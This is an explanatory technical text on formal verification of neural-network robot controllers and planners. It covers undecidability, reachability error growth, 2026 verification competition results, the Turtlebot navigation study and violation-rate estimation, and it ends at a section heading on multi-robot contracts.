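NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and typical cases can be much easier. Four of the tools in the competition solved all 100 of these encoded problems, which had up to 100 variables. But NP-completeness rules out a guarantee that a tool will finish in reasonable time on every network, so the only way to find out whether it will do so for a particular planner is to run it.

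### Graph networks and questions no algorithm can settle

Some learned planners use message-passing graph networks. They represent the map as a graph, and each node holds a few numbers describing, for example, whether a robot is there. In every round, each node computes new numbers from its own and its neighbours', using the same weights everywhere. Because the weights don't depend on the size of the graph, a supplier can train one network and sell it for many warehouses, and would like to verify it for all of them at once.

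In *Fundamental Limits in Formal Verification of Message-Passing Neural Networks* (2023), Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange studied whether any input graph can make a network produce a specified kind of output. The networks give one output for an entire graph, such as a congestion score for the whole warehouse floor. If the graphs can be of any size, with enough neighbours per node and enough detail in each node's data, the question is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly for every such network. This makes it harder than an NP-complete problem, which an algorithm can always solve given enough time.

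Sälzer and Lange also proved that the question is decidable if the network gives a separate output for each node and each node has a known maximum number of neighbours. After *k* rounds, a node's output depends only on nodes at most *k* steps away. Because the number of neighbours is limited, there are only finitely many ways to connect those nodes, and for each one the graph network becomes an ordinary network that a verifier can analyse. On a square grid, a node's output depends on at most 25 cells after three rounds and 61 after five.

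Fixing the map also restores decidability. The running example has 819 free cells, so its graph is finite and the graph network becomes one large ordinary network. That network may still be far too large to verify in practice.

For a graph-based planner, whether verification is decidable depends on a few design choices. It is decidable for a planner that picks each robot's move from a few rounds of messages on a grid. If the nodes are robots rather than cells, the designer has to cap the number of neighbours each one has, for instance by limiting communication range. If the planner feeds a summary of the entire floor into each decision, the second theorem applies only when the size of the floor is limited. A buyer told that a graph planner "is verified for any layout" should ask which restrictions the proof uses. The claim could be true even where the general problem is undecidable, because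 undecidability only rules out a method that works for all networks, and a proof may still exist for a particular one.

It is hard to tell from the competition how large a graph network a tool can handle. Ladner and colleagues mention that one entrant, NNV, now supports graph networks, but they don't list graph networks among the network types in the benchmarks.

### Errors that grow over time

A proof about the closed loop has to cover many steps of the planner interacting with its environment. A common method starts with a set of possible states, such as every position within 10 centimetres of a loading point. It then computes a reachable set, which contains every state the robot could be in one step later, then another for two steps later, and so on. If none of these sets touches an obstacle, the robot can't hit one during those steps.

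The exact sets of reachable states usually have complicated shapes, so tools enclose them in simpler ones, such as boxes. The enclosure contains some states that the robot can never reach, and the next step carries these along and adds more. Manganaris and colleagues identify this "wrapping effect" as one reason early tools for networks in closed loops lost precision so quickly.

A simple case shows how fast this can happen. Suppose each step rotates the set of possible states by 10 degrees without stretching it. After 36 steps, the true set is back where it started. If a tool draws a new upright box around the rotated one at every step, the box gets about 16 percent wider each time and is about 200 times too wide after 36 steps.

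The network contributes its own error, because tools usually bound its output rather than compute it exactly. If *e<sub>k</sub>* is the excess width after *k* steps, *L* the factor by which one step stretches differences between states, and *δ* the new error per step, then roughly

*e*<sub>*k*+1</sub> = *L* *e<sub>k</sub>* + *δ*

If each of 30 steps adds a new error of one millimetre, the excess stays below 1 centimetre when *L* is 0.9, because the controller pulls nearby states together. It reaches 16 centimetres when *L* is 1.1 and 8.7 metres, wider than most aisles, when *L* is 1.3. In practice, *L* and *δ* also rise as the set widens, because more ReLU units remain undecided.

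If the computed set touches an obstacle, the robot may be unsafe or the enclosure may be too loose, so the tool has to return "unknown". Engineers can tighten the enclosure by using more flexible shapes than boxes, or by splitting the starting set into pieces and analysing each one. With splitting, the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Dividing each variable's range into ten pieces requires 10,000 runs for a robot with four state variables.

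ARCH-COMP, an annual comparison of tools for verifying closed loops, included several cases of this kind in 2026. In one case, a network steers a spacecraft towards another for 40 seconds, making one decision per second. Sasaki and colleagues report that simulations look stable, but the reachable set "explodes over time", and no tool has proved the property. In another case, a network balances a pole on a cart and makes 500 decisions in 10 seconds. The tool CORA succeeded only when the starting range of each of the four variables was reduced to 40 percent of its original width, which leaves less than 3 percent of the original volume.

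A verification tool has to model time correctly as well as cover enough of it. Most of these tools assume that the network reads the state at fixed intervals and holds its command until the next reading, whereas immrax assumes that the network reacts continuously. On a single-pendulum benchmark, immrax found a violation of a property that the other three tools had proved.

### What tools can settle in 2026

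VNN-COMP 2026 tested single decisions rather than closed loops. Its main track had 3,373 problems, each with a network, a property and a time limit. The average limit was between 20 seconds and 20 minutes, depending on the benchmark. The tools ran on rented cloud machines with at most one graphics card, so a company that had a week to run them could probably verify more.

The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 94 percent of the problems, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Vibecheck, which two researchers created in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code, came second with 92 percent. PyRAT came third with 79 percent. The table shows how much the results varied between benchmarks.

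| Benchmark | What the network does | Parameters | Inputs | Average time limit | α,β-CROWN | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU | Stabilises a small aircraft with rotors | 275 | 6 | about 30 s | 100% | 10% |
| Cersyve | Certifies the safety of simple controllers | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | about 90 s | 100% | 92% |
| ACAS Xu | Advises aircraft how to avoid each other | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 100% | 100% |
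| ViT | Classifies images with a transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 62% | 35% |
| LinearizeNN | Steers a taxiing aircraft | 203,000 | 4 | 15 min | 100% | 100% |
| MetaRoom | Recognises objects indoors | 466,000–7.4 million | 5,376 | 3.5 min | 99% | 98% |
| VGGNet16 | Classifies photographs | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 min | 100% | 83% |

MetaRoom looks relevant to warehouses because it concerns indoor robots with cameras. However, its high score is for a property that covers only camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre, or a tiny fraction of a degree. A real robot's camera moves much further than that with every bump in the floor.

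Verifiers make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues penalised 94 answers from NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, and one from the winner. Some of these penalties were for claiming a violation without a valid counterexample, rather than for a false proof.

On the transformer benchmark, ACT, which finished tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 problems, while the overall winner proved 123. But ACT gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks, and the designers of this one had filtered out most problems that had counterexamples, so a false proof would be hard to notice. ACT's perfect score is therefore weak evidence that transformers of this size are easy to verify.

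ARCH-COMP 2026 had a smaller scope, with four tools and 12 benchmarks. Its networks have at most 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers, and its controllers have at most 12 inputs. CORA reached a definite result on 21 of the 23 cases it reported, including the cart-pole case with its reduced starting set. Across all tools, definite results took between less than a millisecond and 58 minutes. The benchmarks were the same as in 2025, and the set of solved cases hardly changed, although one tool became much faster.

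The benchmark closest to a warehouse robot is a navigation task. A simplified robot starts at rest somewhere in a square 0.2 units wide and must avoid one square obstacle for six seconds, then be in a goal region at the end. The network makes a decision every 0.2 seconds, so the proof covers 30 decisions. The benchmark includes two networks with the same architecture, which has two hidden layers of 64 neurons. One was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and the other was trained on whole sets of states instead of single states to make it less sensitive to small changes.

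| Tool | Ordinary training | Training on sets |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 412 s | 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 135 s | 22 s |
| JuliaReach | Not verified | 7.6 s |
| immrax | No result reported | 33 s |

CROWN-Reach had to split the starting square into 640 pieces for the first network but only 25 for the second. The result is a closed-loop proof that a learned controller avoids an obstacle and reaches its goal. But the network receives the robot's exact position, heading and speed instead of laser scanner readings, and the environment contains one fixed obstacle and no people or other robots.

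### Why parameter count is a poor guide

The two navigation networks have about 4,600 parameters each, yet CORA took 181 times as long on one as on the other. In VNN-COMP, PyRAT solved 83 percent of the problems for a network with 138 million parameters but 10 percent of those for a network with 275 parameters.

The properties being verified probably explain much of this. The large network classifies photographs, and each problem concerns small changes to one picture, in some cases to a single pixel, so most of the network's units are likely to stay either positive or zero across all the changes considered. The small network controls a moving machine, and each problem covers a whole band of states around the point where the machine should settle.

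Another benchmark, ReluSplitter, rewrites a network so that it computes exactly the same outputs but has more undecided units, which can switch between positive and zero over the required range of inputs. This doesn't change whether the property is true, but makes it harder to verify. The number of undecided units is therefore a better guide to difficulty than the number of parameters. The types of operation matter too, since the transformers in the table are much smaller than the photograph classifier but were harder for the leading tools to verify.

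A practical way to size a network is to run a simple verifier on the actual property and count the cases it leaves unresolved. SuperSimple, a minimal tool written as a baseline, settled 46 percent of the problems in the main track, although 14 of its answers were incorrect.

With these reservations, the results give a rough idea of how deployed planners compare:

- Networks that steer one robot from a dozen or so laser distances, such as those of Marchesini and colleagues, are within reach for rules about a single decision.
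- The same networks are harder to verify in a closed loop, because the tool also needs a model of what the scanner would read from every position. None of the 12 ARCH-COMP benchmarks includes one. If a robot makes five decisions per second, a trip of 31 seconds has 155 of them, about five times as many as the navigation task.
- Networks that model a whole floor, such as Amazon's DeepFleet models with up to 900 million parameters, are a different matter. No benchmark in either competition resembles a property of the entire fleet.

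### Which methods give the strongest guarantees

In a February 2026 survey, Manganaris and colleagues arrange methods for verifying learned robot controllers by the properties each can handle. They find that methods for richer properties tend to scale worse. Their first three families in the table below aim at proof, while the last two give up proof to be more practical.

| Family | How it works | What it can establish | Scale |
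|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete abstraction | Replaces the world with a finite model and checks every run | Any property in temporal logic, if the finite model is faithful | Lowest |
| Reachability analysis | Encloses all states the robot can reach | That the robot avoids one region or reaches another | Moderate |
| Certificate functions | Finds a function, such as a barrier function, whose existence implies the property | That the robot stays safe or settles at its goal | Highest of the three |
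| Run-time monitoring | Watches for errors during operation | That an error has occurred or is about to | High |
| Falsification | Searches for a counterexample | That a property is false, but never that it is true | High |

The order does not show some large differences within families. One branch of reachability analysis, Hamilton-Jacobi analysis, finds the states from which a robot can stay safe under the worst possible disturbance. The traditional form uses a grid of states, and the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Newer versions replace the grid with a neural network, which scales better but gives only an approximate answer.

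Researchers often train a neural network as the certificate function, using a finite sample of runs, and the network may violate the required conditions somewhere between the samples. A verifier must check those conditions over the whole region before the certificate proves anything. In the Cersyve benchmark, which contains such checks, α,β-CROWN proved the conditions for six of the 12 certificates and found counterexamples for the other six.

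Manganaris and colleagues' main objection to discrete abstraction, that a finite model of a robot's environment is unrealistic in most cases, applies less to the 32 by 32 warehouse because a routing grid already consists of cells and steps. The obstacle there is the number of joint states, 10<sup>640</sup>. A robot that steers by laser moves through continuous space, where reachability analysis can currently cover a few seconds and a certificate function could cover a run of any length, if someone can find one and prove it valid. Their survey is less useful for fleets, since they note that researchers have explored formal methods far less for several robots than for one.

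## Verifying the network that steers one robot

A network that steers one robot from about a dozen laser readings is small enough for current tools to analyse, at least for a rule about a single decision. To prove such a rule, a verifier calculates with ranges of numbers instead of testing inputs one at a time.

### A proof for a two-input network

Suppose a very small network sets a robot's speed. Its first input, *x*<sub>1</sub>, is the weight of the load as a fraction of the maximum. Its second, *x*<sub>2</sub>, is the distance in metres to the obstacle ahead. The speed *y*, in metres per second, is the sum of two hidden units:

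*h*<sub>1</sub> = ReLU(2*x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>)

*h*<sub>2</sub> = ReLU(*x*<sub>2</sub> − *x*<sub>1</sub>)

*y* = *h*<sub>1</sub> + *h*<sub>2</sub>

An engineer wants to prove that *y* is at most 1.05 for loads from 0 to 0.3 and distances from 0.5 to 1. These two ranges define the input region, and the proof will apply only to inputs within it.

The engineer then encodes the network and the property for a verification tool. The three equations are enough for this example. For a real network, the engineer exports the trained weights and writes the property as linear conditions on the inputs and outputs, in a standard language such as VNN-LIB.

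Next, the tool bounds the output by passing the ranges through the network. The value of 2*x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub> ranges from 0 − 1 = −1 to 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, so *h*<sub>1</sub> is between 0 and 0.1. Similarly, *h*<sub>2</sub> is between 0.2 and 1. The speed is therefore at most 1.1. This bound is above the limit, so the calculation neither proves nor refutes the property.

The bound is loose because *h*<sub>1</sub> reaches 0.1 only with the heaviest load and the nearest obstacle, while *h*<sub>2</sub> reaches 1 only with no load and the farthest obstacle. No input does both. Splitting the range of loads at 0.15 and bounding each half separately removes most of the error:

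| Load *x*<sub>1</sub> | *h*<sub>1</sub> | *h*<sub>2</sub> | Upper bound on *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.3 | 0 to 0.1 | 0.2 to 1 | 1.1 |
| 0 to 0.15 | 0 | 0.35 to 1 | 1.0 |
| 0.15 to 0.3 | 0 to 0.1 | 0.2 to 0.85 | 0.95 |

The upper bounds for both halves are below 1.05, and together the halves cover the whole region, so the property is proved. If the limit were 0.9, no amount of splitting would prove it, because the input for an unloaded robot one metre from the obstacle is a counterexample, with a speed of exactly 1 metre per second.

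Real tools repeat this step, splitting any piece they can't settle, until they prove every piece or find a counterexample. The initial bounds can be very loose. In a comparison by Corsi and colleagues, an output varied by only 0.0091 over a large input region, but the formal tool Neurify gave a range of 11 units, about 1,200 times the true width.

### Tighter bounds and exact solvers

A tool can also split on the hidden units. In the example, *h*<sub>2</sub> is always positive, so only *h*<sub>1</sub> is undecided. If *h*<sub>1</sub> is zero, the speed is *x*<sub>2</sub> − *x*<sub>1</sub>, which is at most 1. If *h*<sub>1</sub> is positive, the two formulas add up to *x*<sub>1</sub>, which is at most 0.3. Splitting on inputs tends to work well for networks with few inputs, and splitting on hidden units for networks with many inputs.

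Better bounds can make splitting unnecessary. Between −1 and 0.1, the graph of ReLU(*z*) never rises above the straight line (*z* + 1)/11. Replacing *h*<sub>1</sub> with that line gives

*y* ≤ (1 + 10*x*<sub>2</sub> − 9*x*<sub>1</sub>)/11

which is at most 1 over the whole region. This bound is tighter than the interval bound because it keeps *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub> as variables, so a load that raises one unit and lowers the other partly cancels out. α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 competition, combines lines of this kind with splitting.

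An exact solver treats the property as a search for a counterexample. Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2021), in *Formal verification of neural agents in non-deterministic environments*, describe a common encoding that gives each undecided unit a switch *δ*, which is either 0 or 1. For *h*<sub>1</sub> the conditions are:

*h*<sub>1</sub> ≥ 0, *h*<sub>1</sub> ≥ 2*x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>, *h*<sub>1</sub> ≤ 0.1*δ*, *h*<sub>1</sub> ≤ 2*x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub> + (1 − *δ*)

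These conditions force *h*<sub>1</sub> to be 0 when *δ* is 0 and to equal 2*x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub> when *δ* is 1. The solver adds the condition *y* ≥ 1.05 and looks for values that satisfy all the conditions. None exist, which proves the property. The constants in the last two conditions come from the interval bounds, so even exact solvers benefit from computing bounds first.

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) compared verification tools on networks trained for control tasks. Tools based on bounds consistently outperformed exact solvers as the number of properties grew.

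Many steering networks score each action instead of outputting a speed, and the robot takes the action with the highest score. Bounding each score separately often fails to show which action that is. If "forward" scores between 2 and 5 and "left" between 4 and 7, the ranges overlap, even if "left" always scores exactly 2 more. Verifiers can instead bound the difference between the scores. Marchesini and colleagues, for example, added a final layer that subtracts one score from the other.

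### Three ways to fall short of a proof

When a verifier doesn't prove a property, the next step depends on what it returned. A timeout doesn't show whether the property is true, so the engineer can allow more time, shrink the input region or train a network that is easier to analyse.

A spurious counterexample is a violation that the tool's approximation allows because its bounds are loose, but that the real network doesn't produce. In the two-input example, a speed of 1.1 is spurious. Running the network on the suspected input shows that the violation isn't real, and tighter bounds or more splitting may remove the counterexample.

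The network can also violate the rule on an input that no robot could receive. Running the network reproduces the violation, so the error is in the input region rather than the tool. For example, a laser scanner at the centre of a robot can't measure an obstacle 5 centimetres away if the robot's body extends further than that. The engineer should exclude such readings, but only for a reason that holds in the real warehouse, because every exclusion is another assumption.

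### The 2022 study of mapless navigation

In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022) applied these methods to 780 networks for the Turtlebot 3, a small wheeled research robot. The networks were trained for mapless navigation, in which the robot knows the direction and distance of its target but has no map. Each network received those two numbers and seven laser distance readings, spaced 30 degrees apart, with a range of one metre. It had two hidden layers of 16 ReLU units and 483 parameters in all. It could move the robot forward 5 centimetres or turn it 30 degrees left or right.

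The researchers kept the networks small to make verification faster. Earlier work on the same robot had used 64 units per layer and five actions, but networks with 16 units per layer and three actions performed about as well.

The researchers used three reinforcement learning algorithms. DDQN learns to estimate the long-term value of each action. Reinforce adjusts the choice of actions directly, using rewards from complete runs. PPO combines the two approaches and limits how much the network changes in each update. For each algorithm, the researchers kept 260 networks, all with success rates of at least 96 percent in training. These came from 52 training runs with different random starting points, with five networks saved at different stages of each run.

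The study checked six properties, three of which concerned collisions. The network must not choose "forward" if an obstacle is between 0.135 and 0.185 metres away, either straight ahead or 30 degrees to one side, and every other beam reads at least 0.2 metres. The lower limit of 0.135 metres excludes readings that the robot's own body makes impossible.

The other three properties concerned loops in which the robot turns on the spot forever. In an alternating loop, it turns right and then left, so it faces its original direction again. In a left or right cycle, it returns to that direction by making 12 turns of 30 degrees the same way. The networks always output the same action for the same input, so the robot then repeats the same turns.

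A query about several steps has to link each set of readings to the next, since a wall can't vanish when the robot turns. The researchers simplified this by matching the turning angle to the spacing of the beams, so after a right turn, six of the seven readings shift by one position and only one is new. This also reduces the number of cases the solver must search.

The table shows how many networks violated each property. For the cycles, it also gives the number of queries that finished.

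| Property | DDQN | Reinforce | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision ahead | 248 | 254 | 197 |
| Collision on the left | 259 | 255 | 196 |
| Collision on the right | 258 | 252 | 207 |
| Alternating loop | 260 | 145 | 214 |
| Left cycle | 56 of 133 | 5 of 190 | 26 of 224 |
| Right cycle | 56 of 117 | 120 of 217 | 30 of 228 |

Verification found that 778 of the 780 networks violated at least one property, and 752 violated a collision property. The other two were both trained with PPO. Tests on a physical Turtlebot confirmed that networks that failed verification behaved badly.

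The solver, Marabou, usually settled a collision query within seconds, an alternating-loop query within minutes and a 12-step cycle query in a few hours. With a 12-hour limit, 9.6 percent of the 4,680 queries timed out. These were all cycle queries, and they made up almost three in ten queries of that kind.

The two remaining networks differed in how cautious they were. One would move the robot forward with an obstacle just over 0.42 metres ahead, while the other never did so when the obstacle was closer than 0.88 metres. A robot with the second network would probably take longer routes and could fail to reach a target near a wall.

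Networks sometimes lost a good property with more training. Amir and colleagues counted how often a group of five networks from the same starting point satisfied a cycle property at one stage and violated it later. This happened 21 times with DDQN, 10 times with Reinforce and once with PPO. An operator who retrains a verified network therefore has to verify it again.

They also tried a way to find collisions that takes less computation. It starts at the centre of the input region and repeatedly adjusts the input to raise the score of the forbidden action. It found 1,421 of the 2,126 violations that Marabou found, missing a third of them. This kind of search also can't prove that a network has no violations.

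The two networks that passed are less certain to be safe than the study's summary suggests. Amir and colleagues counted a violation only if the wrong action won by a clear margin. For each algorithm, they set that margin higher than the winning margin in 75 percent of ordinary decisions. The proofs therefore don't rule out a network moving towards a nearby obstacle when its scores are almost tied. For the same reason, the number of rejections is, if anything, too low.

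Later results support the main finding. In the 2024 experiment described earlier, a verifier found unsafe inputs in all five networks. Tools have also become much faster. On the 2026 navigation benchmark, one tool verified 30 decisions in 2.3 seconds. This is only roughly comparable with the 12-step cycles because the benchmark's network doesn't use laser readings.

### Counting unsafe inputs

If 778 of 780 networks fail a test, the result does little to help an operator choose among them. Some of the failing networks may choose the wrong action on almost every relevant input, and others on only a tiny fraction. The violation rate distinguishes them by measuring the share of the input region on which a network breaks the rule.

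In the two-input example, the network exceeds a speed limit of 0.95 on only 0.8 percent of the input region and a limit of 0.8 on 13 percent, so neither limit holds across the whole region. The areas where it exceeds each limit are triangles around the same point, at which there is no load and an obstacle is one metre away.

*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) describes an exact way to calculate the violation rate with any verifier that gives definite answers. The verifier checks whether the region contains a violation and whether it contains an input that obeys the rule. If it contains both, the method cuts the region in half and repeats the checks on each half. Eventually every piece is entirely safe or entirely unsafe, and adding up the unsafe pieces gives the rate.

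Counting violations is at least as hard as finding one, and usually much harder. For networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 units, the exact method took three to four hours. With five inputs, it didn't finish within 24 hours.

The faster method, CountingProVe, estimates the violation rate. It samples some violations and cuts the region so that about half of them fall on each side. It then picks a side at random and repeats these steps until the remaining piece is small enough to count its violations exactly. Scaling up that count gives an estimate for the whole region. After 350 runs of this procedure, the smallest estimate is a lower bound on the true rate with at least 99 percent confidence. Applying the same method to the safe inputs gives an upper bound.

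The method took about two hours on the five-input networks and gave ranges 3.6 to 4.8 percentage points wide. For one network from ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, it put the violation rate between 2.35 and 5.22 percent after four hours. An ordinary verifier finds violations of the same property in 34 of the 45 ACAS Xu networks but can't show which of them violate it most often.

Plain random sampling is faster still. If *n* random inputs from a region all obey the rule, then with confidence 1 − *δ*, at least a fraction *R* of the region obeys it, provided that

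*n* ≥ ln *δ* / ln *R*

It takes 459 samples to establish with 99 percent confidence that at least 99 percent of a region is safe. Establishing with the same confidence that at least 99.9999 percent is safe takes about 4.6 million. No finite number of samples can establish that the whole region is safe, so sampling can't replace a proof when the rule allows no exceptions.

*On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to map where the violations are. Its method, RF-ProVe, trains decision trees on sampled inputs. The trees divide the input space into boxes, and further sampling tests each box that appears to contain only violations. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023) presents an earlier method that lists safe boxes with a similar guarantee.

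In one test on an aircraft network, an exact method took 6,352 seconds to map the whole unsafe region. RF-ProVe covered 90.5 percent of it in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06 percent. Such a map can show where to collect more training data or where a runtime checker should take over, but a checker that relied on RF-ProVe's map would miss almost a tenth of the unsafe region.

A percentage is therefore more useful than a yes or no for comparing flawed networks, tracking progress in training and deciding what to repair. It is less useful for approving a network because, as Corsi and colleagues cautioned about their own score, the violation rate treats all inputs as equally likely. A robot whose network has a violation rate of 0.1 percent could still collide every day if the violations occur in a doorway that every robot uses.

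### From one decision to a whole trip

Even a complete proof about single decisions leaves out how they add up. Suppose the robot in the two-input example keeps each speed for 0.2 seconds before the network chooses again. The distance to the obstacle then changes at each step by

*x*<sub>2</sub>′ = *x*<sub>2</sub> − 0.2*y*

With a load of 0.3 and an obstacle half a metre away, the robot hits the obstacle during the eighth step. Its speed never exceeds 0.6 metres per second, so it stays within the limit of 1.05. The collision happens because *h*<sub>1</sub> makes a loaded robot speed up when it gets very close. After one step the distance is 0.44 metres, which is already outside the region the proof covered.

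This crash is a true counterexample, but analysing the closed loop also produces spurious ones. With no load, the robot's speed in metres per second equals its distance from the obstacle in metres, so each step leaves 80 percent of that distance and the robot never touches the obstacle. Suppose a tool bounds the network and the movement separately, starting from distances between 0.5 and 1 metre. To find the smallest possible distance after a step, it subtracts the largest movement from the smallest current distance, although the robot moves slowest when it is nearest. The computed range becomes 0.3 to 0.9 metres, then 0.12 to 0.84, and at the third step it includes a collision.

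*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) shows how to reduce this error by treating the network and the equation of motion as one function. In the unloaded case, the tool can then find that the new distance is 0.8*x*<sub>2</sub>. Repeating this at each step gives a sequence of reachable sets, which engineers call a reachable tube.

Robots keep moving between decisions, so checking only the moments of decision could miss a collision. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) therefore bounds the network's command at each decision, then follows the continuous motion while the robot holds that command. Both calculations describe sets in the same way, so less information is lost between them.

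Other methods change the order of the analysis. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) contrasts stepwise calculation with one-shot reachability, which bounds the state after many steps directly from the starting set. The one-shot method avoids enclosing the set again at every step, but the tool has to analyse many copies of the network at once. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) combines forward analysis from the starting states with backward analysis, which finds the states that lead to a given set. Combining them improved the performance of reachability analysis.

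When these methods time out or return "unknown", simulating runs from the starting set can reveal a real collision, but finding none does not rule one out.

Akintunde and colleagues avoided spurious counterexamples by encoding every step exactly. They also let the environment respond in more than one way. In one test case, a robot on a grid of slippery ice chooses a direction but may slide to either side, much as a warehouse robot's wheel may slip. Each move has three possible results, so ten moves have 59,049 possible sequences. Their program searches these in parallel and stops at the first violation, so it is good at finding faults that appear within a few steps, but longer runs tend to time out. They also proved that no algorithm can always decide whether such a system reaches an unsafe state if the number of steps is unlimited.

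### Grouping states and replacing the network

Predicate abstraction shortens the analysis by grouping states that share certain yes-or-no facts. Suppose a robot starts in one of cells 0 to 3 of a corridor, cell 9 is unsafe, and the network always turns back at cell 7. A tool that uses only the fact "the cell number is at least 5" puts cells 0 to 4 in one group and cells 5 to 9 in another. The robot can move from the first group to the second, which contains the unsafe cell, so the tool finds a possible route to failure.

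The route is spurious because the network turns the robot back before cell 9. The tool adds another fact, "the cell number is at least 8", and uses a solver to check whether the network ever moves the robot from any of cells 5 to 7 into cell 8 or 9. It never does, so the network is safe. The method repeats this refinement until it finds a proof or a real counterexample, or runs out of time.

Solver queries about the network take up most of the verification time. *Formula Neural Networks as Action Policies in Safety-Critical Planning* (Putrich, Bauerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces the network with one that is easier to analyse. In a formula network, each hidden unit combines yes-or-no facts with "and" or "or", as in "the next cell is free and the robot is loaded". A final layer scores each action by adding up weighted formulas.

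The researchers trained formula networks to imitate ordinary neural networks on 26 planning problems, including transport and block stacking. Some formula networks copied only the action the original network chose, while others copied its scores for all actions. The yes-or-no facts came from the conditions in each planning problem. The verifier had 24 hours per problem.

| Network | Average runs reaching the goal | Average runs ending in failure | Proved safe | Proved unsafe | Timed out |
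|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original neural network | 83% | 6% | 4 | 1 | 21 |
| Formula network copying actions | 82% | 5% | 1 | 11 | 14 |
| Formula network copying scores | 57% | 12% | 4 | 12 | 10 |

Copying actions preserved plan quality. Copying scores allowed more safety proofs, but the resulting networks reached the goal much less often. Verification was sometimes much faster, taking 43 seconds instead of more than six hours in the most extreme case.

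But the faster verification mainly produced more refutations. Putrich and colleagues proved neither type of formula network safe on more than four problems, the same number as for the original networks. The comparison of run times is also biased towards formula networks, because they trained several for each problem and selected the one with the best verification result. Verification of the original network timed out in 21 cases, and random runs exposed failures in 18 of them.

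If a formula network itself steers the robot, its proof applies directly. A proof about a simplified copy used only for analysis does not. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) verifies such a copy, a decision tree that imitates the network in control. If the two disagree on a fraction *ε* of decisions, the network's probability of failure over *H* steps may exceed the tree's by up to *H* × *ε*. With one percent disagreement and 100 steps, that margin is 100 percent, so the proof guarantees nothing about the network. In simulation the two were much closer, with collision rates of 0.3 percent for the tree and 0.2 percent for the network, but simulation does not prove that the gap is always this small.

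### Networks with memory and runs without end

Some networks carry numbers, called a hidden state, from one decision to the next. A robot can use this state to keep track of a person who has just walked behind a shelf. The verifier then has to consider the possible values of the hidden state as well as the possible sensor readings.

Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, presented a method for such networks at AAMAS 2025, a conference on autonomous agents. It covers temporal properties with a time limit and many without one. Their small example has two inputs between 0 and 1 and a memory *z* that starts at 0:

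*z*′ = ReLU(ReLU(*x*<sub>2</sub> − *x*<sub>1</sub>) − ReLU(*x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub>) + *z*)

The property is that *z* is at most 2 after three steps. The amount subtracted is always at least as large as the amount added, so *z* stays at 0, and an exact encoding of all three steps proves the property. Interval bounds allow *z* to grow by 1 at every step, so they give an upper bound of 3 and the result is "unknown".

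The method tries bounds first because they are fast. If the bounds are inconclusive, it uses them to fix the state of as many ReLU units as possible, then passes the rest to an exact solver. On a simulated lunar lander, ten steps took 7 to 9 minutes, compared with 23 to 37 minutes for an exact encoding alone. Hosseini and colleagues describe the improvement as about an order of magnitude, but their figures show a factor of 1.3 to 4 from the fourth step onwards.

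For properties without a time limit, the method looks for a finite pattern that shows whether the property holds over an infinite run. To refute "eventually *p*", it searches for a lasso, a run that returns to an earlier state without *p* ever becoming true. The system can repeat that loop forever, as the Turtlebot does when it turns right and left on the spot. The search needs the exact encoding because loose bounds could make two different states look the same.

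To prove "always *p*", the method searches for an invariant, which is a set of states that contains every starting state, that no step can leave, and whose states all satisfy *p*. In the earlier argument about robots reserving cells, the invariant was the set of all states in which no two robots share a cell.

On a standard task of balancing a pole on a cart, the method proved in under 12 seconds that a network with two layers of 16 units keeps the pole up forever. It refuted the same claim in under three seconds for a network with one layer of 16 units. For a third network, with one layer of 32 units, it proved the strictest of three limits on the pole's angle in 41 seconds but ran out of time on the two looser ones. Proving the strictest limit also proves the looser ones, so a timeout is weak evidence that a property is false. All of these results are for a simplified pole and cart, because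 the method replaces the nonlinear equations of motion with straight segments.

Hosseini and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can settle every property that has no time limit. Their method can therefore return "unknown" well before its computing time runs out, if it searches to a chosen depth and finds neither a lasso nor an invariant.

Memory makes it harder to tell whether a counterexample could really happen. A verifier may find a combination of sensor readings and remembered numbers for which the network outputs "forward" and steers the robot into a shelf. But the remembered numbers may be ones that no sequence of real observations could produce.

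In *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Marzari and Marchesini (2026) trained a classifier to recognise realistic memories, using examples recorded while the network controlled a simulated robot. Their method samples memories that the classifier accepts and estimates how many of them lead to a violation, with a stated margin of error and confidence level. This filters out many counterexamples that no robot could meet. However, the classifier learns what is realistic from training conditions, so it could reject a memory that becomes possible only after someone rearranges the warehouse.

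## Extending a proof from one robot to a fleet

A proof about one robot treats every other robot as part of the environment, which means 99 others in the 32 by 32 warehouse with 100 robots. If the environment model lets them move in any way, no planner passes verification, because another robot can always drive into one that has stopped. But if the model describes them exactly, the verifier has to account for every joint state of the fleet. A workable proof has to assume enough about the other robots to rule out collisions without modeling each one exactly.

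### Contracts between robots

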